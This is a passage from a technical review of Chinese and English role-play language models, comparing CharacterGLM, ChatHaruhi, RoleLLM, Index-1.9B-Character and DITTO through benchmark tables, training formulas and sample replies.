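| GPT-4 | 43 to 48 | 35 to 43 | 55 to 40 | 44 to 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 to 45 | 44 to 41 | 48 to 40 | 46 to 43 |
| MiniMax | 47 to 47 | 49 to 42 | 47 to 47 | 48 to 45 |

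CharacterGLM's large lead over GPT-3.5 in the ratings almost disappears in the paired test, probably because a few bad replies can lower the rating of a whole conversation. At the rate found in the fault analysis, GPT-3.5 would step out of character about three times in 20 turns. An annotator rating the whole conversation might take off a point or more for that, but in the paired test GPT-3.5 would lose only those three turns.

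The paired test also helps the weaker model. When annotators reject a bad reply from GPT-3.5, the conversation continues from CharacterGLM's better one, so GPT-3.5 has good examples to imitate and fewer of its own mistakes to build on. In the ratings test, each model continued from its own earlier replies.

A preference also doesn't show how much better one reply is than another. If CharacterGLM's good replies were much better than GPT-3.5's and its bad ones only slightly worse, its ratings would be much higher even though the two models had similar numbers of wins.

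The characters also differed, because annotators made up their own in the ratings test, whereas here the developers chose them from their test set and from users' conversations with the deployed model. The developers had trained on some such user conversations and don't say whether they kept the test characters out of the training data. In another paired test against GPT-3.5, ten annotators created four characters each, and Zhou and colleagues report that CharacterGLM did better on all three aims.

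The ratings are more relevant to someone choosing a companion app, because users have whole conversations with one model. The paired test is a more controlled comparison of single replies, but a three-point gap means little in a test of this size. If each character had one 20-turn conversation, each pair of models was compared 480 times, and the standard error of the gap would be about four points. The actual error would be larger, because choices within one conversation are not independent.

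CharacterGLM's clearest success is its 15-point lead over GPT-4 in love scenes. Zhou and colleagues think GPT models are too neutral for emotional scenes. They also report a 14-point lead for characters in the virtual love category, but these are probably much the same conversations counted a second way. The results for celebrities and interviews are also close to each other, and against GPT-4 they are identical.

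In one of the printed love scenes, a character named Qin Yan wants to apologise for bullying the user at school, which he did because he had a crush on them. The user demands to know exactly what he did. MiniMax's version of Qin Yan asks to forget the past and start again. CharacterGLM's version admits to putting insects in the user's cup, hiding a broom and pulling the user's hair, and the annotator preferred this answer.

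CharacterGLM seems to have made these details up, since the printed description of Qin Yan doesn't include them. This does no harm here because Qin Yan is fictional, and invented details can make him more convincing. They can be misleading when the character is a historical figure. Character-LLM, for example, incorrectly made Beethoven's mother a seamstress.

### Longer conversations and longer replies

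Zhou and colleagues say that CharacterGLM is particularly good in long conversations. They compared it with GPT-3.5 and MiniMax in blocks of five turns. Annotators preferred MiniMax by 3 points in the first five turns, but CharacterGLM led it by 2 points in turns 6 to 10, 5 in turns 11 to 15 and 7 in turns 16 to 20.

The improvement came from small talk and interviews. In love scenes, CharacterGLM led by 4 points at the start, fell 8 points behind in turns 11 to 15 and finished 1 point ahead. The test ran for only twenty turns, which is short for a companion that someone may talk to every day. Since both models continued from the same conversation at every turn, the test doesn't show how well either would stay in character on its own. The CharacterGLM paper lists long-term memory as a problem for future work.

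Annotators also tended to prefer longer replies. CharacterGLM led MiniMax by 5 points when its reply was longer and trailed by 1 point when it was shorter. In interviews, however, CharacterGLM won even with shorter replies. In a printed example where the models play Elon Musk in an interview, MiniMax answers with a numbered list of his companies, as an assistant might, while CharacterGLM answers in an ordinary paragraph.

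### What CharacterBench found

*CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a larger test a year later, was less favourable to CharacterGLM. It covered 18 models in Chinese and English. Seven of the researchers had also worked on CharacterGLM, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

The full benchmark has 3,956 characters, and its test set has 3,250 examples. Each example gives the model a profile and part of a conversation, ending with a message that the researchers chose to test a particular quality. This is more efficient than waiting for a relevant subject to come up. For instance, to test whether a character from seventeenth-century England keeps to the knowledge of his time, the user asks whether he is familiar with computers.

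An LLM judge called CharacterJudge scored the replies. The researchers made it by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on scores from human annotators. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.68 in Chinese and 0.64 in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached only 0.45 and 0.46, even with a prompt that told it what to look for.

| Model | Average, Chinese | Average, English | Human-likeness, Chinese | Engagement, Chinese | Factual accuracy, Chinese |
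|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.82 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 3.34 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 3.69 | 3.74 | 3.21 | 3.32 | 2.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 2.43 |
| CharacterGLM (API) | 3.54 | 3.46 | 2.87 | 3.16 | 2.61 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.21 | 3.19 | 2.70 | 2.95 | 2.26 |

GPT-3.5 now scores higher than CharacterGLM on average, and on human-likeness and engagement, where CharacterGLM was well ahead in 2023. CharacterGLM is better at remembering earlier parts of the conversation and, in Chinese, at factual accuracy. CharacterGLM-6B has the lowest average in Chinese and is tied for the lowest in English.

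The other specialised models did little better. In Chinese, all four commercial role-play models scored below all four commercial general models, although Baichuan-NPC was only 0.01 behind GPT-3.5. In English, the three role-play models with scores also came below all four general models. Zhou and colleagues conclude in *CharacterBench* that a general model with a suitable prompt can replace a specialised one. Some of the general models were newer than CharacterGLM, which makes the comparison less fair, but GPT-3.5 belonged to the same generation.

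The reversal on human-likeness needs more caution because CharacterJudge is less reliable on this quality, with a correlation of 0.52 in Chinese. It also scores one reply at a time, so a model that becomes repetitive over 20 turns would lose fewer points. When the benchmark's ranking of ten models was compared with a new human ranking, the rank correlation was 0.83 for fictional characters but only 0.53 for the other categories, which include virtual love. CharacterGLM may therefore have performed better in love scenes than its average score suggests. Even so, the results show that its 2023 ratings don't prove that training beats prompting in general. DITTO's developers also tested CharacterGLM.

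The researchers then tried to improve CharacterGLM-6B by fine-tuning it on the best-scoring replies from the benchmark's training set. This made no difference: annotators preferred the new version in 38.4 per cent of turns and the original in 38.7 per cent.

They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The fine-tuned model wrote several replies to each prompt, and CharacterJudge's scores determined which were better. For a prompt *p*, a better reply *r*⁺ and a worse reply *r*⁻, the standard DPO loss is

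$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(r^{+}\mid p)}{P_0(r^{+}\mid p)} - \log\frac{P(r^{-}\mid p)}{P_0(r^{-}\mid p)}\right]\right)$$

Here *P* is the probability the model now assigns to a reply, and *P*₀ is the probability it assigned before DPO. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly differences affect the training. The loss falls when the better reply gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the worse one.

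Annotators preferred the DPO-trained version to the original by 42.2 to 34.3 per cent. The test involved only ten annotators with two characters each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the 2023 team could have made more use of its users' corrections, since each rejected draft and its corrected version would have made a suitable pair for DPO.

### The commercial model

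Zhipu bought Lingxin shortly before the CharacterGLM preprint appeared. TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023) cites a 22 September report that Zhipu, already an investor, had acquired the whole company at a valuation of hundreds of millions of yuan. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua professor and the senior author of *CharacterGLM*, founded Lingxin in late 2021.

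Lingxin and Zhipu launched CharacterGLM as a product for education, companionship, games and entertainment. Examples in Zheng's news report, *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商”*, include practising English with an AI teacher and confiding in a virtual friend.

Zhipu kept selling a specialised role-play model even after *CharacterBench* found that general models could handle role-play. In November 2025 it charged 1 yuan per million tokens for the model, CharGLM-4. Zhipu AI's *CharGLM-4* recommends it for emotional companionship, game characters, digital doubles of celebrities, virtual presenters and text adventures. The company has since listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026).

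CharGLM-4 can take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, although Zhipu AI advertises very long memory. If a token is roughly one Chinese character and messages are as short as those in the released corpus, that leaves room for a profile and about 160 exchanges. For characters to remember more, a service has to retrieve older messages.

The sample request for developers casts the model as Su Dongpo, an eleventh-century poet. His role in the profile is to help people find some ease in busy modern life, and a user tells him that work has been going badly. This Su Dongpo has to understand the modern world to help, whereas Character-LLM's protective scenes would train a historical figure to be puzzled by it.

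## ChatHaruhi and RoleLLM, built from scripts and a stronger model's answers

ChatHaruhi and RoleLLM, both from 2023, start from a character's actual lines, which fans of the novel or television series know, whereas a CharacterGLM profile describes how the character talks. A script alone makes poor training data because it is short and its characters never answer a user's questions. Both teams therefore had a stronger model write answers in each character's voice, then trained a smaller model on those answers.

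### Turning novels and television into scenes

ChatHaruhi began as a spare-time project in a Chinese study group. It is named after Haruhi Suzumiya, the heroine of a series of Japanese novels and anime. *ChatHaruhi* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 characters, including eight from *Harry Potter*, three from *The Big Bang Theory* and seven from *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, a martial-arts novel by Jin Yong.

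In an early trial, the team fine-tuned chatbots directly on characters' dialogue, and the chatbots hallucinated more. Minor characters also had too few lines to train on. The team decided to store the original scenes and search them for each question.

Novels need the most processing. For each sentence, a language model records who is acting and what they do or say, inferring the speaker from context if necessary. A simple program then cuts the result into scenes, prioritizing short ones with few characters and little narration. Later projects, such as CoSER and ArcANE, extract scenes from whole novels automatically.

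Film scripts and fan websites name the speakers, but television subtitles usually don't. For subtitles, a second model identifies the speaker by comparing each voice with labelled samples, and a person corrects the mistakes, often by watching the episode again. This took so long that the team did it for only two characters, Haruhi and Li Yunlong, an army commander in a Chinese war drama.

The team stored Qiao Feng, a hero of *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, as two characters to see whether the two versions would answer the same question differently. In the novel, he takes the name Xiao Feng after learning that he was born a Khitan.

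### One question, from retrieval to answer

A training example in *Haruhi52K*, a published version of the ChatHaruhi data, shows how retrieval works. Duan Yu, a young man from the kingdom of Dali, has just met Qiao Feng and asks for his full name.

An embedding model first turns the question *q* into a vector, *f*(*q*). It has already done the same for every scene *d* in Qiao Feng's store. The program compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction:

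$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{f(q)\cdot f(d)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert\,\lVert f(d)\rVert}$$

Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a scene can match a question that uses different words. The program adds the closest scenes to the prompt, up to 1,500 tokens when GPT-3.5 generates the answer.

The prompt for Duan Yu's question contains three scenes. In one, Duan Yu says he is lucky to have met such a hero. In another, he asks whether he looks like Murong Fu, whom Qiao Feng had mistaken him for. In the last, a stranger asks whether he is speaking to Chief Qiao of the Beggars' Gang.

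The prompt starts with an instruction to play Qiao Feng, followed by the scenes, the recent conversation and the new question. The instruction tells the model to reuse lines from the novel where it can, because Li and colleagues found that chat models otherwise avoid repeating text from their prompts. The prompt includes at most 1,200 tokens of conversation, or about six to ten exchanges, so the model can't see older ones.

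Qiao Feng answers that he is the chief of the Beggars' Gang and that people call him the "Iron Palm chief". His name and position match the retrieved scenes, but the title is wrong. The Iron Palm gang belongs to another of Jin Yong's novels, *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*, and has a different leader. The model that wrote the answer added the false title even though retrieval had supplied the right facts. A small model trained on this example will learn the false title too.

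Retrieval can also reveal too much. Wang Duoyu, the hero of a Chinese film comedy, has to spend a fortune in a month and keep the reason secret. Li and colleagues found that their chatbot didn't keep the secret well. Retrieval may make this worse, because the scenes that best match a question about the money probably explain why he has to spend it.

### Training ChatHaruhi's small model

The team extracted 22,752 exchanges. To turn a scene into a training example, they used everything before the character's first line as the question. ChatHaruhi, running on a large commercial model, then generated the answer with similar scenes in its prompt. Nearly half the time it also generated several more turns, which the team kept.

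Some characters still had too few examples. The team showed ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Claude some of a character's existing exchanges, asked for about ten more, and kept only the questions. ChatHaruhi answered these in the same way. This produced 31,974 simulated exchanges, bringing the total to 54,726.

The team used them to fine-tune ChatGLM2-6B, which they describe as a 7B model, for three epochs. Each training example included the retrieved scenes so that the model would learn to answer from them, as it would have to in use.

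The team also trained a version on the 22,752 extracted exchanges alone. Even this version seems to have learned from generated answers, because Li and colleagues describe a planned third version as the one that would use the characters' original lines.

The abstract of *ChatHaruhi* states that automatic and human evaluations showed an improvement, but according to the body of the report, both were still in progress. The published evidence consists of sample answers. In one set, Leonard asks Sheldon, the arrogant physicist in *The Big Bang Theory*, what he thinks of geography:

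| Model | Sheldon's answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instruction only | Defines the subject at length, then praises his own mastery of it |
| ChatGPT with scenes | Calls borders arbitrary, then leaves to order his regular Chinese takeaway |
| ChatGLM2, instruction only | Asks why anyone would want to study it |
| ChatGLM2 with scenes | Dismisses it as "just a bunch of maps and stuff" |
| ChatGLM2, fine-tuned, with scenes | Compares it to a maze of equations, then offers to help |

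The scenes clearly improved ChatGPT's answer, which reflects Sheldon's fixed routines. The benefit of fine-tuning is less clear, since the trained model sounds more educated than the untrained one but ends by offering guidance, as an assistant would.

### RoleLLM's four stages

ChatHaruhi teaches a model at the same time how a character speaks and what the character knows. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) separates the two and collects training data for each in a different way.

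RoleLLM begins with profiles of 100 characters, 95 English-speaking and five Chinese. GPT-4 helped choose characters with distinctive ways of speaking from 940 film and television scripts. They include Sherlock Holmes, Shrek, HAL 9000 and Abraham Lincoln. Each profile contains a description, any catchphrases and the character's dialogue from the script. GPT-4 wrote most of the descriptions and catchphrases, and the researchers checked them.

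The next stage, Context-Instruct, supplies knowledge about the character. GPT-3.5 uses a piece of the profile to write questions and answers for the character, and it rates each question and explains the rating. Asking Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, about his life on Krypton gets a low rating because Krypton is Superman's planet. Asking why he is angry about Spider-Man's behaviour also gets a low rating because it is unclear which behaviour is meant. The researchers generated at least 400 questions per character, dropped the 30 per cent with low ratings, and then removed about two thirds of the rest as near-duplicates.

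RoleGPT, which supplies the style, is GPT-4 with a prompt containing the character's description, catchphrases and the five script exchanges that best match the question by keyword. The prompt presents these exchanges as earlier turns of the same chat. GPT-4 ranked this format first 63 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the same exchanges in a single block and 9 per cent for a prompt with no exchanges.

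RoleGPT then answered ordinary requests in character. Playing Hannibal Lecter, it gave the number of items in a list of three fruits and added, "Quite the charming little selection of fruits, isn't it?"

The last stage, role-conditioned instruction tuning, trains a small model on both sets of answers. Each example starts with the character's name, description and catchphrases, which a user can later replace, as with a CharacterGLM profile. The researchers used adapters to train LLaMA 7B on the English data and ChatGLM2-6B on the Chinese data, and named the results RoleLLaMA and RoleGLM.

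### RoleBench and its tests

The full dataset, RoleBench, has 168,093 samples. RoleGPT wrote 147,609 of them by answering 2,979 general requests as many different characters. Context-Instruct produced the other 20,484, which are questions about particular characters. When experts reviewed a sample of the data, they found that every answer addressed the request, 84 per cent also reflected the character's style and personality, and 77 per cent got the style, personality and knowledge right. In one of the failures, Travis Bickle, the taxi driver from *Taxi Driver*, talks about himself in the third person.

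Wang and colleagues scored the models with Rouge-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has ℓ words, the answer has *n* and the reference has *m*, the usual score is

$$F=\frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

Suppose the reference is "The Black Pearl is my ship". The answer "My ship is the Black Pearl" means the same thing but scores 0.50, because the longest shared sequence is "the Black Pearl". The false answer "The Black Pearl is my compass" scores 0.83.

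The researchers compared each model's answers with three sets of reference answers. RoleGPT's answers to general requests test style, the original plain answers to those requests test general accuracy, and the Context-Instruct answers test knowledge of the character. They held back 300 of the 1,500 English requests for testing. Separately, they trained RoleLLaMA on 80 characters and tested it on ten new ones. The scores below are out of 100.

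| Test | Model | Style | General accuracy | Character knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, familiar characters | LLaMA 7B | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| | Alpaca | 24.2 | 35.3 | 27.0 |
| | Character.AI | 41.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| | RoleLLaMA | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| | RoleGPT | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 |
| English, new characters | LLaMA 7B | 13.2 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| | Alpaca | 23.2 | 35.3 | 25.9 |
| | RoleLLaMA | 41.3 | 41.1 | 25.7 |
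| | RoleGPT | 60.2 | 53.2 | 29.9 |
| Chinese, familiar characters | ChatGLM2 | 39.4 | 50.6 | 31.0 |
| | RoleGLM | 50.5 | 52.6 | 34.1 |
| | RoleGPT | 53.7 | 57.5 | 24.8 |

RoleGPT has an advantage on style because the references are other answers it gave to the same requests, so its score is more of an upper limit for the small models than a competing result.

Three graduate students also compared answers to 500 requests in each language. They preferred RoleLLaMA to RoleGPT 52.0 per cent of the time and RoleGLM to RoleGPT 52.4 per cent of the time. Both results are effectively ties, which is impressive for such small models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rate was 55.8 per cent for RoleLLaMA but only 36.4 per cent for RoleGLM.

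### Why style transfers more easily than facts

RoleLLaMA can imitate a character it has never trained on. Its style score for new characters is about three times LLaMA's, while its knowledge score is almost the same as LLaMA's. (The style score is even higher than for familiar characters, possibly because RoleLLaMA had already seen other characters answer some of the same requests.)

This difference makes sense because the prompt describes how the character speaks and lists the catchphrases, and the model has learned from many thousands of examples to turn such a description into a voice. But if the prompt doesn't say what happened to the character in the third act, the model must already have that information in its weights. RoleBench also contains more training data for style, with about 1,500 styled answers for each English-speaking character but only about 200 answers about the character's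 life and work.

Training on style alone may even lower a model's knowledge score. Wang and colleagues trained one version of RoleLLaMA only on RoleGPT's answers, and it scored 21.4, below the untrained LLaMA's 25.5. RoleGLM trained in the same way scored 19.2, far below ChatGLM2's 31.0. Adding the Context-Instruct data raised the two models' knowledge scores to 38.1 and 34.1 and lowered their style scores by less than three points.

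These knowledge scores should be treated with caution. In Chinese, RoleGPT scored lower than ChatGLM2, but it is hard to believe that a model with six billion weights contains more information about the Monkey King than GPT-4 does. RoleGPT probably lost points for its wording, whereas RoleLLaMA had trained on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote in the same format as the references. The test questions also came from those the filters had removed, many of which closely resembled a training question. A high score therefore shows that the model can reproduce what it was trained on, but not that it has learned the character's story.

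The results for new characters are not entirely consistent either. In another comparison, apparently on a smaller set of questions, RoleLLaMA scores 35.0 for knowledge of new characters, and 28.1 when trained without the Context-Instruct data. Training on other characters' facts can't have taught the model facts about the new ones, so it may have learned how such answers are usually phrased.

A model can learn to copy a large model's voice without learning its reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked models playing the pirate captain Jack Sparrow whether the weights 10, 9, 8 and 7 kg run from heaviest to lightest. RoleGPT's answer was "Aye, that be a yes". RoleLLaMA's answer began "Why yes, mate" but continued "nope, none heavier nor lighter than each other". The researchers counted RoleLLaMA's answer as correct and praised its style.

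RoleLLaMA does better when asked about Sparrow's most prized possession, naming his ship, the *Black Pearl*. RoleGPT names his compass but then breaks character by saying that it once belonged to the infamous Captain Jack Sparrow.

The small models also learn never to refuse, because the researchers removed every answer in which a character declined to respond. For example, the Monkey King, a character from a sixteenth-century novel, correctly explains how hydrogen peroxide kills bacteria. RoleBench rewards such answers, which Character-LLM's protective scenes are meant to prevent.

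DITTO later studied style and knowledge separately in cross-supervision experiments. *HonkaiChat* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried another way to supply facts. It based its pipeline on ChatHaruhi's, but first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 17 MB of text about the game *Honkai: Star Rail*, then on 5,000 examples of dialogue for one character, half of them synthetic. When asked about an "imaginary tree", the model no longer made up a tree in London and instead mentioned "imaginary force", a concept from the game. The team had planned to add retrieval but did not.

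### Training with retrieved lines

Wang and colleagues found that retrieval did not help their small models. When they replaced the Context-Instruct data with retrieved script lines, placed in the prompt during both training and use, RoleLLaMA's knowledge score was 19.1, lower than with neither. Adding retrieval to Context-Instruct lowered RoleLLaMA's score from 38.1 to 36.7 and RoleGLM's from 34.1 to 25.3. Wang and colleagues think the retrieved lines were often irrelevant and distracted the models. Their test also favours Context-Instruct, because a character's real lines look little like GPT-3.5's reference answers.

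Bilibili, a Chinese video site, built a role-play model around retrieved lines. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Index-1.9B-Character, which has 1.9 billion weights, less than a third as many as ChatHaruhi's small model. Bilibili's *Index-1.9B* repository already offered it for download in 2024.

The Bilibili team extracted dialogue from public scripts, transcripts and character profiles, and filtered it with a reward model trained to score role-play answers. About 80,000 dialogues remained, covering more than a thousand characters. For each training example, a search finds lines the character has said elsewhere that are relevant to the current exchange and adds them to the prompt.

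This is essentially ChatHaruhi's training method with over thirty times as many characters. The larger number probably matters, because a small model can't memorise a thousand characters and has to learn to use the lines of dialogue in its prompt. It can then do the same for characters it wasn't trained on. A user can add a new character without further training by uploading a file of the character's dialogue and a short description.

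Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark:

| Model | Overall | Consistency | Conversation | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterYuyan-RLHF | 3.360 | 2.856 | 4.037 | 3.188 |
| Index-1.9B-Character | 3.109 | 2.676 | 3.789 | 2.862 |
| GPT-4 | 3.006 | 2.697 | 3.448 | 2.873 |
| CharacterGLM | 2.937 | 2.493 | 3.623 | 2.695 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.381 | 2.101 | 2.749 | 2.293 |

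Index-1.9B-Character ranked eighth of 18 models, ahead of several with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The team took the other models' scores from a 2024 paper, so the comparison includes no recent models.

The character model's lead over GPT-4 comes entirely from conversational ability. GPT-4 is slightly ahead on consistency with the character, where retrieved lines should help most. Bilibili's ordinary chat model was trained on a lot of text from online forums, which the team says made its conversation more engaging. The same text may account for some of the character model's score. The team did not test the character model without the retrieved lines, so the results don't show how much those lines contribute.

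## DITTO, a model that writes its own training data

ChatHaruhi and RoleLLM trained small models on answers that a stronger model had written. For DITTO, posted in January 2024, Lu, Yu and colleagues at Alibaba instead had a chat model write questions and answers for about 4,000 characters, then trained the same model on them (*Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, 2024).

The DITTO paper raises several objections to copying GPT-4. Copying requires a better role-player to exist already, so it offers no way to build the first one. Models that imitate GPT-4 also pick up its style more easily than its facts, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output.

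### The characters already in the model

A language model's pretraining data includes encyclopaedia articles, novels and interviews, so the model already has material on thousands of characters. Lu and colleagues therefore describe it as a "superposition" of characters, an idea they take from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. An ordinary chat model talks like an average of all these characters. If this is right, role-play training mainly has to teach the model to pick out one character and use what it has already learned about them.

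Later experiments give the idea modest support. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder but kept the rest of the profile. On a 5-point scale of consistency with the character, GPT-4o's score fell from 2.88 to 2.79 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 3.25 to 3.23, while Llama 3.1 405B's hardly changed. The drops may be small because the profile still named the character's friends, which could identify the character. *ACTOR* (2026) reports that adding book titles and character names made every model more accurate.

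### Writing the questions and answers

DITTO takes its characters from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. It ranks real and fictional people by how many pages about them Wikidata links to, which puts the most famous first. Each profile combines a character's Wikidata entries with their Wikipedia article.

The program pairs each character with another at random, so Alice from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* might be paired with someone from the American cartoon *Family Guy*. The model reads both profiles and writes three questions that one character can answer but the other can't, because of their era, age, occupation or fictional world. It also has to explain each choice.

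Lu and colleagues call a question about the Cheshire Cat role-specific for Alice because it suits her, and one about the plot of *Family Guy* contrastive because she shouldn't be able to answer it. Pairing the characters produces both kinds without anyone having to list what Alice doesn't know. Annotators checked 400 of the questions and found that larger models wrote more suitable ones, but even the largest made noticeable mistakes.

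The model then answers each question with Alice's profile in its prompt. For the question about the Cheshire Cat, it only has to find the relevant passage and put it in her words. Lu and colleagues call this reading comprehension, which ordinary chat models can already do. They expect it to produce fewer invented facts than asking GPT-4 to write dialogue from memory.

For the question about *Family Guy*, the model is instructed to refuse as Alice and explain why, step by step. These refusals serve the same purpose as Character-LLM's protective scenes, but as with Newton's reply about planes, an explanation can reveal knowledge the character shouldn't have.

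The resulting dataset, WikiRole, has 3,902 characters and 7,086 conversations, 3,902 in English and 3,184 in Chinese. Each conversation has about five questions.

### Why the profile has to go

Before training, Lu and colleagues remove the profile from each example and leave only a short introduction, such as this one from their tests: "You are Edward III of England, king of England." If the profile stayed in the prompt, the model could learn to copy from it. When the model has to produce the same answer about the Cheshire Cat without the profile, the best way to make that answer more probable is to draw on what it has already learned about Alice.

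Other researchers call this kind of training context distillation. Let *c* be the full prompt with the profile, *s* the short introduction, *q* the question and *r* an answer. If *P*₀ gives the model's probabilities before training and *P* its current ones, the average loss over the answers it might have written is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P_0(\cdot\mid c,q)}\left[-\log P(r\mid s,q)\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_0(\cdot\mid c,q)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid s,q)\right)+H$$

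The first term on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. *H* depends only on the original model, so training can't change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the model answers from the short introduction exactly as the original model did from the full profile. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses the same divergence as its loss and suggests that repeated rounds of the method might resemble giving a model "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

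*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) says developers usually store a text in a model's weights by training the model on varied questions about that text. DITTO has only about five questions per conversation, which is too few to store 4,000 biographies this way. It has to teach the model a more general habit of recalling whatever it knows about the person named in the prompt.

This works only if the model has already learned something about the person. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that fine-tuning mostly teaches models to use facts they have already learned. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on a mixture of facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. Its accuracy on other previously learned facts reached 93 per cent within two passes, then fell by about 15 percentage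 points as it learned the new ones. When the researchers left out the new facts, its accuracy stayed stable.

Choosing famous characters reduces this risk for DITTO but doesn't remove it. A small model may have learned in pretraining who Edward III was, but not a detail it later copied from his article. Training it to give that detail without the article teaches it to state things it hasn't learned.

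### Identity, knowledge and refusal

The test, WikiRoleEval, has 498 questions for 100 characters who are not in the training data. Every model receives only the short introduction. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the test questions and also acts as the judge, scoring each conversation in three ways:

- **Identity:** the judge reads the conversation and picks the speaker from four candidates. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing would give 0.25.
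- **Knowledge:** the judge compares the answers with the relevant facts from the profile and gives a score from 1 to 10.
- **Rejection:** people have marked which questions the character shouldn't be able to answer. The score is the share of questions that the model correctly answers or refuses.

Giving the judge the relevant facts improves on tests that rely on its memory. The identity score is harder to interpret, because a judge can recognise Alice from a mention of the Cheshire Cat even if the answer doesn't sound like her. Rejection scores can also look better than they are. If 60 per cent of the questions were answerable, a model that never refused would score 0.60. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model Han and colleagues tried on the CHARM test, declined only 64 per cent of the questions it should have.

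Lu and colleagues warn that their test doesn't cover emotion or charm, and recommend human judges for those.

### The results

| Model | Identity | Knowledge | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, before | 0.52 | 3.87 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-7B, after DITTO | 0.82 | 4.97 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-14B, before | 0.52 | 4.15 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-14B, after DITTO | 0.90 | 6.03 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-72B, before | 0.54 | 4.92 | 0.67 |
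| Qwen-72B, after DITTO | 0.90 | 6.64 | 0.82 |
| CharacterGLM | 0.75 | 4.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 7.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.92 | 8.33 | 0.91 |

After training on its own answers, Qwen-72B beat GPT-4 on identity and came close on rejection, but remained a full point behind on knowledge. Qwen-Max, Alibaba's commercial model, came first on all three. CharacterGLM scored low on knowledge partly because it had learned to play characters from full profiles, and this test gave it only a name and a brief description.

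The "before" scores come from special versions of Alibaba's Qwen chat models, made for this experiment without any role-play training, so they were worse at playing characters than the released versions. Some of DITTO's gain may only restore what the released models could already do. On the role-play questions in MT-Bench, an established test of chat models, Qwen-72B improved only from 8.13 to 8.43 out of 10.

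Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ERABAL*, give a better idea of the gain for ordinary models. They couldn't obtain DITTO, so they made similar contrastive questions from their own data, which GPT-4 had written. Training on these questions raised Mistral-7B's identity score from 0.73 to 0.81 and Baichuan2-13B's from 0.70 to 0.79, far less than the 30 points Qwen-7B gained. Their knowledge scores rose by 0.6 and 0.8 points. The experiment tests the effect of the contrastive questions, but not of training a model on data it wrote itself.

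Tang and colleagues also consider DITTO's questions too easy. *Family Guy* is obviously outside Alice's world, but a user might ask what the Cheshire Cat said as it swam beside her in the pool of tears, although the animal swimming there was a mouse. ERABAL trains models on questions with such hidden false claims. Its best version of Mistral-7B reached 0.93 for identity and 0.89 for rejection. The questions are hard to write, and annotators found that only 74 per cent of a sample fully hid the false claim.

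### What the smallest model learned

A smaller experiment by Lu and colleagues helps show what DITTO's training does. They gave the untrained Qwen-1.8B the instructions from the data-writing stage and tested it with and without the profile. The table lists these results beside the model's main test scores.

| Qwen-1.8B | Identity | Knowledge | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short introduction | 0.60 | 3.13 | 0.65 |
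| Untrained, instructions without profile | 0.76 | 3.77 | 0.73 |
| Untrained, instructions with profile | 0.77 | 4.40 | 0.79 |
| After DITTO, short introduction | 0.78 | 3.81 | 0.73 |

The trained model scored almost the same as the untrained model given good instructions and no profile. Training this model seems to have done little more than make the instructions unnecessary. That fits *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), which found that context distillation can build instructions into a model's weights. Lu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the larger models, which have more knowledge to recall and may have gained more from training.

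### Teachers and learners of different sizes

In DITTO, the teacher and the learner are the same model, so a better result could come from better training data or from a more capable learner. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues ran a cross-supervision experiment. They had Qwen models of four sizes (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B) each write a set of training data, then trained each size on each set. They compared each learner's test scores with those of its teacher, which took the test with the profiles in its prompt.

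Every learner scored higher than its teacher on identity, even when the teacher was much smaller, but lower on knowledge and rejection. This comparison is uneven because the teacher had access to the answers, while the learner had to rely on its training.

The 1.8B model's knowledge score rose only slightly when it learned from the 72B model instead of from itself. The 7B and 14B models also gained little from larger teachers. A small model can copy a well-informed answer about Edward III in training, but this doesn't help it recall facts about the different characters in the test.

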